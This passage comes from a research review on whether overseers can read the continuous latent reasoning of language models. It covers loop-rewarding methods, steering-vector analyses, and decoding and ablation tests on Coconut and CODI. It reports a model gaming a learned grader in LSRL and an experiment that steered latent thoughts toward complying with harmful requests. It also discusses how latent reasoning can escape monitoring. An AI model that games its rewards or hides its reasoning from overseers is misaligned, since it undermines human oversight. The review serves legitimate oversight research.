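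RLTT also made the model less dependent on its later loops. The larger model solved 81.2% of MATH-500 with two loops when trained with RLTT, compared with 71.6% with four loops and the same token limit when trained with GRPO. If that held generally, developers could run a model with half as many unreadable layers between words and lose only a few points of accuracy.

### Rewarding loops on ordinary text

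Tang and colleagues' method, LoopRPT, rewards individual loops without sampling solutions. It uses existing text and concentrates on words that are hard to predict. The reward for each loop is the log-probability it gives to the true next word, minus the log-probability a teacher gives to that word. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. LoopRPT also penalizes loops beyond the point where the teacher would stop. It trains the exit gate on this reward with a policy gradient, while training the hidden states on ordinary word prediction, with more weight on the better-scoring loops.

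On the hardest words, the 2.6B model's accuracy with early stopping rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while the average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28. GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.4%. Continuing ordinary training on the same text gave 82.4%, so most of that gain seems to come from the method. For the 1.4B model, the gain on GSM8K was less than one percentage point.

The largest gain came when the models had to answer GSM8K problems without writing any reasoning. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points for the 1.4B model and 26.0 points for the 2.6B model. Tang and colleagues present this as evidence of better internal reasoning. It also means the models depend less on reasoning that an overseer can read.

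### Grading text decoded from each loop

Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, gives the reward more information about what happens inside the loop. Huginn runs for eight loops, and a program decodes the state after each one into a passage of text, using the model's closing layers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then grades each passage on two scales. One covers consistency and clarity, and the other covers progress towards a solution. The total reward is

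0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (the sum of the eight passage scores)

Each passage score runs from 0 to 1, and later loops count slightly less, so the eight scores can add up to 7.7. If the code follows the published formula, the passages can contribute up to 2.3 and a correct answer only 0.7, although Ren describes the split between them as dominated by the outcome.

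Ren trained add-on matrices, equal to 0.17% of Huginn's parameters, on 500 GSM8K problems. A control run used the same training but rewarded only the final answer.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 loops | 13.5 | 5.6 | 24.1 |
| Final-answer reward, 8 loops | 14.5 | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| LSRL, 8 loops | 17.8 | 6.9 | 26.1 |
| Original, 32 loops | 24.9 | 11.2 | 28.0 |

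On GSM8K, the graded passages account for about three quarters of the improvement, or 42 more problems solved. On MATH, they add 0.6 points. Running the original model for 32 loops worked better than LSRL on all three benchmarks but took four times the computation.

LSRL grades every loop, but its formulas add the grades into one number per attempt, which then changes the probability of the final text, as in ordinary GRPO. RLTT uses a simple reward that acts on every loop directly. Nobody appears to have combined the two by giving each loop its own grade and applying it to that loop.

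### Scoring the hidden states themselves

*Latent Thinking Optimization* scores answers using the model's latent states rather than the text. The researchers sampled five answers to each training problem from Huginn and trained a small classifier to predict from the latent trajectory whether each answer was correct. The trajectory includes the states behind every word of the answer, so the classifier makes its prediction after the model has finished answering.

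The classifier ranked a correct trajectory above an incorrect one almost every time on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and about 80% of the time on MBPP. Its predictions improved as it received more of the 32 loops, then levelled off.

To answer a new problem, the method samples several trajectories and picks one at random as a candidate. It accepts the candidate with probability

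exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r is the classifier's score for it, r_max is the highest score in the sample and β sets how strict the selection is. With β = 0.1, a trajectory that scores 0.3 below the best one has a 5% chance of acceptance. The method repeats this until it accepts one. Always taking the top-scoring trajectory would be simpler, but it would exploit the classifier's mistakes more. The model's weights never change, so *Latent Thinking Optimization* is a way of choosing among attempts, although its authors describe it as optimising a policy.

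Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for majority voting. The gains on SVAMP, MBPP and a commonsense test were about two points each. The small gain on SVAMP is surprising for such an accurate classifier. The classifier may mostly detect which problems Huginn can solve, which doesn't help to choose between attempts at the same problem. Majority voting didn't help on SVAMP, which would make sense if repeated attempts usually agree.

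The method also works on models without loops. When the researchers treated the successive layers of ordinary models as a trajectory, the gains were larger. Llama 2 7B rose from 47.3% to 77.6% on SVAMP, compared with 59.8% for majority voting. None of the baselines was a trained classifier that read only the written answer, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add to the information in the text.

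### Whether rewarded loops become easier to read

RLTT pulls every loop's prediction towards the word the model eventually writes. An overseer who decoded an early loop would then see that word sooner, but might see less of how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model works out 30 in its first loop and 40 in its second before it writes 70. RLTT would push both early loops to predict 70. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) instead trains each loop to decode to the next step of the problem. In a puzzle where Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, the first loop has to decode to Max, the second to Eve and the third to Kai. A later stage grades only the final answers, to test whether the steps persist without labels. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) also supervises intermediate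 values at every loop. Both methods depend on problems whose intermediate answers are known in advance.

Ouro's early loops are easy to decode because each was trained to predict words, but their answers can differ from those of later loops. Zhu and colleagues asked the model whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and the second loop's answer matched the fourth's for only 36% of 1,000 pairs. They take the changes as a sign that the loops help determine the answer and don't merely justify one already chosen. An overseer who relied on the second loop would often have been wrong about the fourth loop's answer. Williams and Tureci found that the hidden states at the second loop were more similar to the final ones after RLTT than after GRPO (0.87 against 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). They compared the vectors on 30 problems, which doesn't show whether a person could read them.

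LSRL is the only one of these methods that rewards clear wording inside the loop, so it is the most likely to keep intermediate states close to words. Ren concludes that the latent states evolve towards explanations that people can follow, but supports this with only one decoded problem. In that problem, John makes 750 planks from 30 trees and sells tables that each take 15 planks. Before LSRL, the model's first passage was mostly repeated filler. After LSRL, the first passage had the right number of planks and the last had the right profit, $12,000, but the third applied the price of a table to every plank and got $222,000. Ren suggests that the grader sometimes scored such mistakes too highly, which let the model game the reward.

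Fluent passages are also weaker evidence than they look, because each one is roughly what Huginn would write if it stopped after that loop. Training could therefore improve the writing without making the states a better record of the reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that the same state in the original Huginn could decode to digits through the closing layers and to words like "friendships" without them. Even with the more suitable decoder, intermediate results did not appear before final ones in simple sums. A direct test of Ren's claim would decode states from many problems in both the LSRL model and the control that had only the final-answer reward, then change those states to see whether the answers change to match.

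The classifier in *Latent Thinking Optimization* gives an overseer a probability that the answer is right, but no explanation. Using it doesn't change how readable the model's internal states are, because the model's weights stay fixed. That would change if developers trained the model to raise the classifier's score, and they would run the same risk of reward hacking that Özeren and Assenmacher ran with their value head.

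## Mechanistic studies of trained steering vectors

Trained steering vectors make it comparatively easy to check what a reward taught a model, because training adds only one constant vector per layer. For Qwen2.5 14B, this adds about 245,000 parameters to the existing 14.7 billion. If researchers can't explain this change, they are unlikely to explain what a reward changes in latent reasoning.

### How much of the gain the vectors recover

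Sinii and colleagues trained such vectors for seven models on the DeepScaleR problems. An attempt earned a reward if its boxed answer was correct. The training method, a relative of GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. As a baseline, they also trained all of each model's weights with the same kind of reward. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

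| Model | Original | Steering vectors | All weights trained | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

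Some of these gains have little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.9% to 57.5% on MATH-500. A constant vector can't hold the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of different problems, so the model must already have been able to solve many of them and had probably been failing to present its answers properly. The vectors also match only one recipe for full training, and others have done better. That recipe brought Qwen2.5 7B to 77.3% on MATH-500, while two versions that other teams trained with rewards reached 78.2% and 81% to 82%, and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 reached 88.1%.

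The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. It finds that later training mostly uses representations the model already has, and that models trained with rewards learn when to activate them. This would help overseers, who could look for changes in how a model uses familiar features instead of searching for new ones.

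*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to science questions, programming and instruction following, with five models of up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained a complete model with rewards, then trained vectors to make the original model imitate it, rather than rewarding the vectors directly. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain. The vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not been trained with rewards, and in some settings the training collapsed. Cai and colleagues think this is because reward training leaves a model close to its starting point, while imitating a more distant teacher takes corrections that vary with the input.

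### One layer at a time

Vectors at 28 or 32 layers can interact, which makes the effect of each one hard to isolate. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained a vector at a single layer, with none at the others, and repeated this for every layer of two models. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. In every row except the second, the models sampled each token from their predicted probabilities, as in training.

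| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, always picking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Original model with a fixed first word | 25.5 | 13.4 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best middle layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
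| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Turning off random sampling in the original models (second row) produces 37% of the gain from vectors at all layers for Qwen and 70% for Llama. Much of the gain from training evidently came from the models becoming less erratic. Once Qwen had vectors at all layers, turning off random sampling barely changed its score.

### The last layer and the word "To"

The logit lens converts a hidden state into word probabilities. It multiplies a vector from any layer by each word's output vector, which the model itself does only with its final hidden state. For a steering vector at the last layer, this is close to what the model does, since no later layer can transform the vector before the model scores the words.

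In Qwen, "To" had a lens score of 42.5, and no other token in the top ten reached 20. The vector adds the same amount to the score of "To" at every position, but this matters mainly where "To" was already a plausible choice. For example, adding 3 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 20, which would raise a probability of 5% to 51% but a probability of 0.001% to only 0.02%. When Sinii and colleagues measured the resulting changes on 256 prompts, the largest were at the first word of the answer.

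If the vector helps by making answers start with "To", the original model should also improve when its answer is started with that word. It did, by 11.2 points, which is about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and 39% of the gain from vectors at all layers. An answer that opens with "To" probably continues with something like "To solve this problem, we first need", which leads the model into working through the steps.

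The explanation works less well for Llama. The lens ranked "final" first and "Step" second, both with weak matches, but the measured changes were largest for "Step" at the start of the answer. Writing "Step" for the model raised accuracy by 1.7 points, 12% of the gain from vectors at all layers. So even at the last layer, the lens suggests candidates, and researchers still have to measure the vector's effect on real text.

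### The next-to-last layer

A vector at the next-to-last layer has one more layer to pass through. Sinii and colleagues traced its path through that layer with path patching, which replaces one internal signal and leaves the rest of the computation alone, to see what depends on that signal. They fed the vector into one part of the last layer at a time.

The vector could affect attention by changing the weights, which set how much each position draws on each earlier position, or the values, which are the content that the weights combine. In Qwen, feeding the vector into any single part of the weight calculation had little effect, but feeding it into one of the four sets of values gave the full gain of the next-to-last-layer vector.

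A short calculation shows why the weights hardly matter. Suppose a position gives weights a₁, a₂ and so on to earlier positions with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and the steering vector adds the same c to every value. The weights sum to 1, so

Σ aⱼ (vⱼ + c) = Σ aⱼ vⱼ + c

Attention produces the same c whichever words the model attends to, so the vector could just as well skip attention and go straight to the MLP. A vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at that point did at least as well, with 38.8%. The original vector kept more than half of its gain when they made it skip attention without retraining it. When it skipped the whole layer and affected only the word scores, it did worse than at full strength but better than the vector trained for the last layer.

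In sample passages, the vector favoured "To" at the start of paragraphs and "calculations" over "solution". In Python code, it favoured line breaks and the symbols that open comments. Sinii and colleagues suggest that avoiding "solution" might keep the model from ending too early, but this is a guess from a few passages, and they didn't test it as they tested "To". They found where the vector acts but not what the MLP does with it. In Llama, no single part of attention accounted for the effect, which seems to depend on several parts together.

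### The middle layers

The most effective single vectors are in the model's middle layers, where one vector achieves about 90% of the gain from vectors at all layers. Sinii and colleagues leave explaining how these vectors work to future research.

An earlier paper by Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to steering vectors trained on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took the 50 tokens closest to each vector and used OpenAI's o3 model to sort them into themes. At layer 2, the themes were programming terms and names such as "Antonio" and "Switzerland". Layer 17 had "correctness", "necessity" and "confirmation", and layer 30 had "Because", "Therefore" and "However". They suggest that the model checks its steps around layer 17 and links them together near the end.

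Lists of words are weak evidence for this conclusion. A language model can find a theme in many lists of 50 tokens, so the themes should be compared with those it finds for random vectors. The lens also leaves out everything that later layers do to the vector, as Sinii and colleagues acknowledge. To support the claim about checking, they would have to show that the model checks its work less often when they remove that vector.

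The later paper shows that the effect of a middle-layer vector does not simply turn into the vector that training would have found at a later layer. The change caused by Qwen's layer-14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 with the separately trained vector at layer 15, where 1 is a perfect match. Its similarity with the vector trained at each later layer fell to 0.11 by layer 20 and was 0.15 at the last layer. That is still above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a space this large, so a little of the middle vector's effect may still go through "To". It would help to know how much a middle-layer vector improves a model whose answers already start with that word.

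The results of combining vectors also suggest that they do different things. In Qwen, pairing the vector from layer 25 with the one from layer 14 or 16 nearly matched the score from using vectors at all layers, while vectors from neighbouring layers often interfered with each other. In Llama, no pair reached the all-layer score.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that the path patching in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* covers only the last two layers, although steering usually works best in the middle. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced the effects of middle-layer vectors through to the output in three small models. Their vectors control whether a model refuses a request, and none came from reinforcement learning. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer accounted for 85% of the effect. Freezing all the attention weights reduced the effect by only 9%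 on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. This fits the finding for Qwen's next-to-last layer.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the logit lens can miss a vector's meaning. For one vector, the closest tokens included "httphttps" and the Italian word for disambiguation. After they multiplied it by the value and output weights of individual attention heads, the closest tokens included "forbidding" and "safety". So a middle-layer vector that looks like nonsense may become readable after attention heads transform it. Refusal is easier to study than mathematics, though, because it is a single behaviour that shows in the first few words of a response.

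### Many vectors with the same effect

Fully explaining one vector might not explain what the reward does in general. Cai and colleagues trained a set of vectors, then trained a new set at right angles to it at every layer, and repeated the process. On a science benchmark, the first set gave a 1.5B model an accuracy of 67.5%, and the eighth still gave 62.0%. Training can therefore reach a similar score through different vectors. For the same reason, equal accuracy doesn't show that full training changes the model the way a steering vector does.

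Cheng and colleagues made refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but relied on largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. An explanation in terms of connections might therefore hold for many vectors.

Cai and colleagues also measured how much of the trained vectors' squared length lies in the tenth of directions along which the original model's hidden states vary most. It was 1% to 2%, compared with 10% for a random vector. An overseer who summarised hidden states by their main directions of variation, a common way to simplify such data, would therefore miss nearly all of the change the vectors make.

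In ordinary reward training, a shift into those main directions began before the model's score visibly fell and grew as training collapsed. A tool that removed this part of the training signal kept training stable for 2,000 steps. Developers could measure the shift to detect failing training without being able to read any hidden state, but the measurement doesn't show what a successful run has taught the model.

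### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation is most useful to an overseer if it predicts what a model will do in untested cases. The "To" experiment comes closest to this, since it used the explanation to predict the result of a different intervention. But the prediction covered only average accuracy on mathematics problems, not which problems the model would now get right or how it would behave on other tasks.

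Moving steering vectors between models tests whether the vectors rely on something the models share. Sinii and colleagues swapped vectors between related models, such as a base model and its instruction-trained version. In most cases, the borrowed vectors gave a worthwhile part of the gain from the model's own vectors, which suggests that further training left the useful directions largely in place. Vectors wouldn't be expected to transfer between unrelated models, because their coordinates have no common meaning.

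Cai and colleagues compared steering vectors for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The more similar the vectors for two subjects, the more training on one improved performance on the other, and similarity accounted for 91% of the variation in these gains. With only six pairs of subjects, that figure could easily be too high. Still, the result suggests that overseers might predict where a learned change will spread by comparing vectors, even if they can't interpret them.

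In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before training starts, how it will change a model. They use features of a model's hidden states to find concepts that separate the two sides of preference data, which are pairs of responses marked as better and worse. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, makes models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The method requires complete responses to compare, but when a model reasons in continuous thoughts, the final answer may be the only readable part of each response.

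### From a constant vector to a changing one

Several of these results depend on the steering vector being constant, but a latent trajectory has a new vector at every step of every problem. With six continuous thoughts per problem, a Coconut model produces 3,000 vectors on MATH-500, so reading one with the logit lens gives little information about the others.

The calculation that took attention out of the picture also fails. If the change at position j is cⱼ instead of the same c everywhere, attention passes on

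Σ aⱼ cⱼ

which depends on the weights. To follow the change, researchers would have to know where the model was attending at each step, as well as what the vectors contained.

Removal tests are also harder to interpret for continuous thoughts than for steering vectors. Subtracting a steering vector restores the original model, which can still write out its reasoning, so any difference between the two comes from the vector. Removing a continuous thought takes away part of the reasoning, so a wrong answer afterwards shows that the model needed something at that step, but not what it was. Like continuous thoughts, the vectors that LatentSeek adjusts differ from problem to problem, but the model turns them into words.

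This problem already appears to a lesser degree in the middle layers. A constant vector is the same for every input when it is added, but its effect varies with the input once the next layer processes it. Cai and colleagues think this is why fixed vectors work well in early and middle layers and poorly near the output, where few layers remain to adapt them. If so, having few remaining layers makes the vectors near the output both the easiest to explain and less effective.

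Cai and colleagues tested a vector whose direction is fixed but whose strength depends on the hidden state at each token. It did better than a constant vector at all four late layers they tried, while a constant version with the same number of parameters did not. At late layers, the strength was usually close to either 0 or 1, so the vector worked much like a switch. With 16 adjustable directions instead of one, accuracy approached that of training all the weights in the layer.

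Researchers could still study this kind of change even though it varies. They could decode the single direction, as Sinii and colleagues did with "To", and then record the tokens at which the model switches it on. With 16 directions, they would have to track 16 numbers per token, which is still far fewer than thousands. Whether this approach could work for latent reasoning depends on how many directions a latent trajectory uses and whether each direction keeps the same meaning across problems.

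## Tests of whether latent thoughts do the reasoning and can be decoded

Whether a model's answer depends on its continuous thoughts is a separate question from whether a person can read them. A model could rely heavily on vectors that nobody can decode. It could also produce vectors that decode clearly to 30, 40 and 70, yet compute its answer of 70 without using them. Decoding helps an overseer only if the decoded steps are the ones that led to the answer.

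### Swapping thoughts between questions

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its latent steps by changing those steps and checking whether the answer changes. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared written reasoning with five Coconut-style continuous thoughts in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Then, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they swapped the reasoning between questions, so that a model answered one question with the reasoning for another. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers that changed, both in per cent.

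| Model | Written: before swap | Written: after swap | Written: answers changed | Coconut: before swap | Coconut: after swap | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

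The wrong written reasoning cost the models between 19 and 50 points. The wrong continuous thoughts cost them at most 3.4.

A second experiment tried to steer the reasoning so that the model would comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then made the smallest change to each vector that stopped the probe from classing it as harmful. Changing the written reasoning succeeded in 50% and 58% of cases for the two Llama models and in about 12% for the other two. Changing the continuous thoughts succeeded in 0% to 10%. A similar attempt to give the models a happier personality worked in 47% to 100% of cases through the written reasoning and in 4% to 18% through the continuous thoughts.

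Zhang, Tang and colleagues also planted shortcuts, either by making some answer options correct more often than others or by putting a passage full of hints before a question. The Coconut models picked up these cues, and the researchers conclude that continuous thoughts are placeholders that hide a reliance on surface patterns.

The swaps are good evidence that, on this test, these models did not use most of the information in their thoughts, but they are weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, while many MMLU questions require recalling a fact, with few intermediate steps. A written chain also tends to end by naming an answer, so a model that follows the wrong chain will usually answer incorrectly.

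*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) suggests a further reason. It found that Coconut's vectors for different problems become nearly identical after two steps, so swapping them would change very little. Its proposed method keeps the vectors distinct. When the researchers made their trained models ignore the latent steps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for a 3B model and 6.5 for an 8B model, so some latent models do depend on their thoughts.

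### How CODI learns its continuous thoughts

Much of the work on decoding uses CODI (Shen, Yan et al., 2025), which trains a model by self-distillation, with the same model acting as teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out a solution and then the answer. As the student, it is given only the question and learns to answer after generating six continuous thoughts.

Both versions introduce the answer with "The answer is:". Training pulls the student's hidden states at that colon towards the teacher's, using the combined loss

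α × (teacher's word-prediction loss) + β × (student's word-prediction loss) + γ × (average of |h_teacher − h_student| over all layers)

The distance term sends its training signal only through the student's states. For Carmen's puzzle, the teacher reads 10×3=30 and 5×8=40 before it reaches the colon. The researchers leave out the last step, 30+40=70, because the teacher could copy 70 from it, and its hidden state would then hold little about the reasoning. With the full method, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 31.7% when the last step was left in, and to 24.5% without the distance term.

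The loss doesn't specify what each continuous thought should contain, but the thoughts often decode to intermediate results. Shen and colleagues looked at the five most likely tokens for each thought on problems that CODI had answered correctly. The expected results appeared among them 97% of the time on one-step problems, 84% on two-step problems and 75% on three-step problems.

### Removing the latent steps

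Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six continuous thoughts each, and tested them on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In each test, they stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and had the model answer immediately. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning that a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

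| Base model and test | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, removing all six thoughts left almost every answer unchanged. This casts doubt on the idea that Coconut searches several paths at once, because Hao and colleagues created ProsQA to show that ability. On arithmetic, the models did need some of their thoughts, from about four of the six for the GPT-2 version of Coconut to just over one for the Llama version.

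*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and CODI after removing all their thoughts. On ProsQA, Coconut went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI stayed at 80.0%. On GSM8K, Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%. Coconut's drop probably overstates what its thoughts contribute. GPT-2 solves about 17% of these problems when trained only to answer directly, so removing the thoughts seems also to put Coconut in a situation it can't handle. A Coconut variant trained throughout with varying numbers of thoughts scored 39.1% without them and 30.8% with them.

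A fairer comparison uses one model that can answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained such models and found that the GPT-2 version of Coconut solved 94.2% of ProsQA with or without its thoughts. A separate GPT-2 trained only on answers solved 76.0%. The improvement therefore came from seeing written solutions during training, not from the extra steps at test time. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 5.9 points for the GPT-2 version of CODI. For the other three models, the change ranged from −2.4 to +0.9 points.

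These GSM8K results may understate the benefit of latent thoughts. Training the GPT-2 version of Coconut on three modes together lowered its latent accuracy from 33.1% to 22.1%, so practice at answering directly may have taught the model to bypass its thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe set out to extend an informal forum experiment with the same design. That experiment found a gain of 4.9 points for the Llama version of CODI, whereas they found a loss of 2.4 points.

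### Where the answer depends on the thoughts

Swapping gives clearer results when a problem can't be solved without an intermediate value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI pairs of short calculations with the same last input but different intermediate values, and therefore different answers. They copied the hidden states at one position from one problem to the other. Copying them at the marker that opens latent mode made the model give the other problem's answer in 90% of cases. The rate was 80% at the first latent step, 72% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth.

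Unlike the answers of the models tested on MMLU, this model's answers depend on the content of its early vectors. But the largest effect came at the opening marker, before the model had fed any vector back to itself, so it had already done some of the calculation while reading the question.

Aswal and colleagues found something similar by restoring vectors instead of replacing them. They gave a model a different question, which changed its answer, and then put back the hidden states from the original question at chosen positions. On arithmetic, putting back all the continuous thoughts brought Coconut and CODI closest to their original output, but on ProsQA it had no effect.

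Even on ProsQA, changing the thoughts could change the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the few directions in each thought that the model's output was most sensitive to, and multiplied the thought's component along them. Large multiples flipped Coconut's answers significantly more often than the same change along random directions. They conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. For an overseer, a removal test with no effect shows that the model doesn't need its thoughts on those problems, but unusual thoughts might still change what the model does.

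### Searching for the expected solution

Because the models hardly used their latent thoughts on logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe attempted decoding only on GSM8K. They used the logit lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each latent position, then wrote a program that works backwards through the lists to find a known solution. For Carmen's puzzle, the program starts from the answer, 70, and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40.

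When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the search found the reference solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and automatically counting numbers from the question as found raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% by this last standard, but only 8% to 17% when the search had to find the question's numbers too, because they mostly stored results without the numbers used to compute them. This omission is harmless, since a model can get those numbers from the question.

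The program found solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even when it could pick the best of five. This makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, although the comparison may be too easy. The published search first checks that a solution's final number is among the model's ten most likely answers, and a solution to another problem will usually fail that check. Longer solutions were harder to find. The rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI.

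When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the gap between the rates for right and wrong answers as evidence that the models usually follow the expected steps when they succeed. But part of the gap comes from the method, because every right answer passes the first check automatically and only about half of the wrong ones do. Among the wrong answers that passed, the rate must have been roughly 50% to 70%, which is not far below some of the rates for right answers.

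Sometimes the decoded numbers reveal the mistake. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model had to find how much she started with. The vectors decoded to 40 and then, most strongly, to 140, which was the model's answer. The model had evidently added the $40 allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it. An overseer could have caught that error without knowing the right answer was $60.

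### Checking a decoded step without the solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method for problems with no known solution. It treats the most likely whole number at each latent position as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each calculation by changing a number in the question.

In their example, Ali has won 22 medals, his friend Izzy has won 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One of the vectors decodes to 17, which could come from 22−5 or, less sensibly, from 5+22−10. When the researchers changed 22 to 23, the decoded number became 18, which fits both calculations. Changing 5 to 6 made it 16, and changing 10 to 20 left it at 17. Both of these results fit only 22−5.

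The tests covered 460 problems in which every number was different and took up a single token. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the method found a complete solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass one of three such checks, 84% if it had to pass two and 67% if it had to pass all three. The strictest figure is the most informative because the loosest standard lets false explanations through, such as the nonsensical 5+22−10, which passed one check.

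For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it answers incorrectly. An overseer could treat a missing solution as a warning sign, but would often have no explanation for the wrong answers, which most need one.

Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered the rate by up to 49 points with Coconut, but changed it by at most 8 points with CODI. The Llama version of Coconut also needed the fewest thoughts in the removal test, so its thoughts may have contained less reasoning to find.

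These checks change the question without directly editing the vector. They show that the decoded number changes as expected if the model is carrying out the proposed step, but the model could still compute its answer from something else. Liang and Pan tested directly whether the answer depends on the vectors by swapping them.

### Small experiments on CODI

Several people have posted small, informal experiments on CODI, mostly with one Llama 3.2 1B model trained on simple problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe one such forum study, from which they borrowed their three-mode design. On three-step problems, that study found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth latent vectors, and patching showed that the model needed them. In *Latent reasoning sprint 2*, a probe trained to tell intermediate results from final answers also responded most strongly at steps 3 and 5.

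Other informal results are less clear. A "tuned" logit lens adds a learned correction at each layer, which should make vectors easier to decode. In *Latent reasoning sprint 3*, this lens sometimes produced only a number close to the final answer, and the layer and step where the answer appeared varied by prompt. Shen and colleagues noted that CODI's thoughts often attend to the numbers used in each calculation. neverix argues in *neverix's Shortform* that this pattern must be specific to simple arithmetic.

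A more ambitious approach is to train a second language model to answer questions about the vectors. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, which their author calls unpolished, describe an attempt with CODI. The second model's explanations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what CODI was thinking about, it replied with 72, the final answer to the problem. All of its training tasks had involved the final answer, so it had learned to predict that answer but had learned little about the intermediate steps.

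Larger efforts of this kind have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that models trained to explain hidden states hallucinate and give vague answers. Such a model may also be able to reconstruct the original text from a hidden state and work out a sensible explanation from that text, whether or not the model being explained reasoned that way. The paper's changes to training made the explainers more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

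### How decoding can mislead

A search for an expected solution can miss a different one. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut appears to have added all three numbers at once, so the search failed to find 76, although the reasoning was sound and almost entirely readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found failures where the logit lens could not show a percentage or a number that takes up several tokens. They argue that their rates are therefore a lower bound. This is reasonable for problems like the crabs, but it holds in general only if the other undecoded cases resemble the ones they examined.

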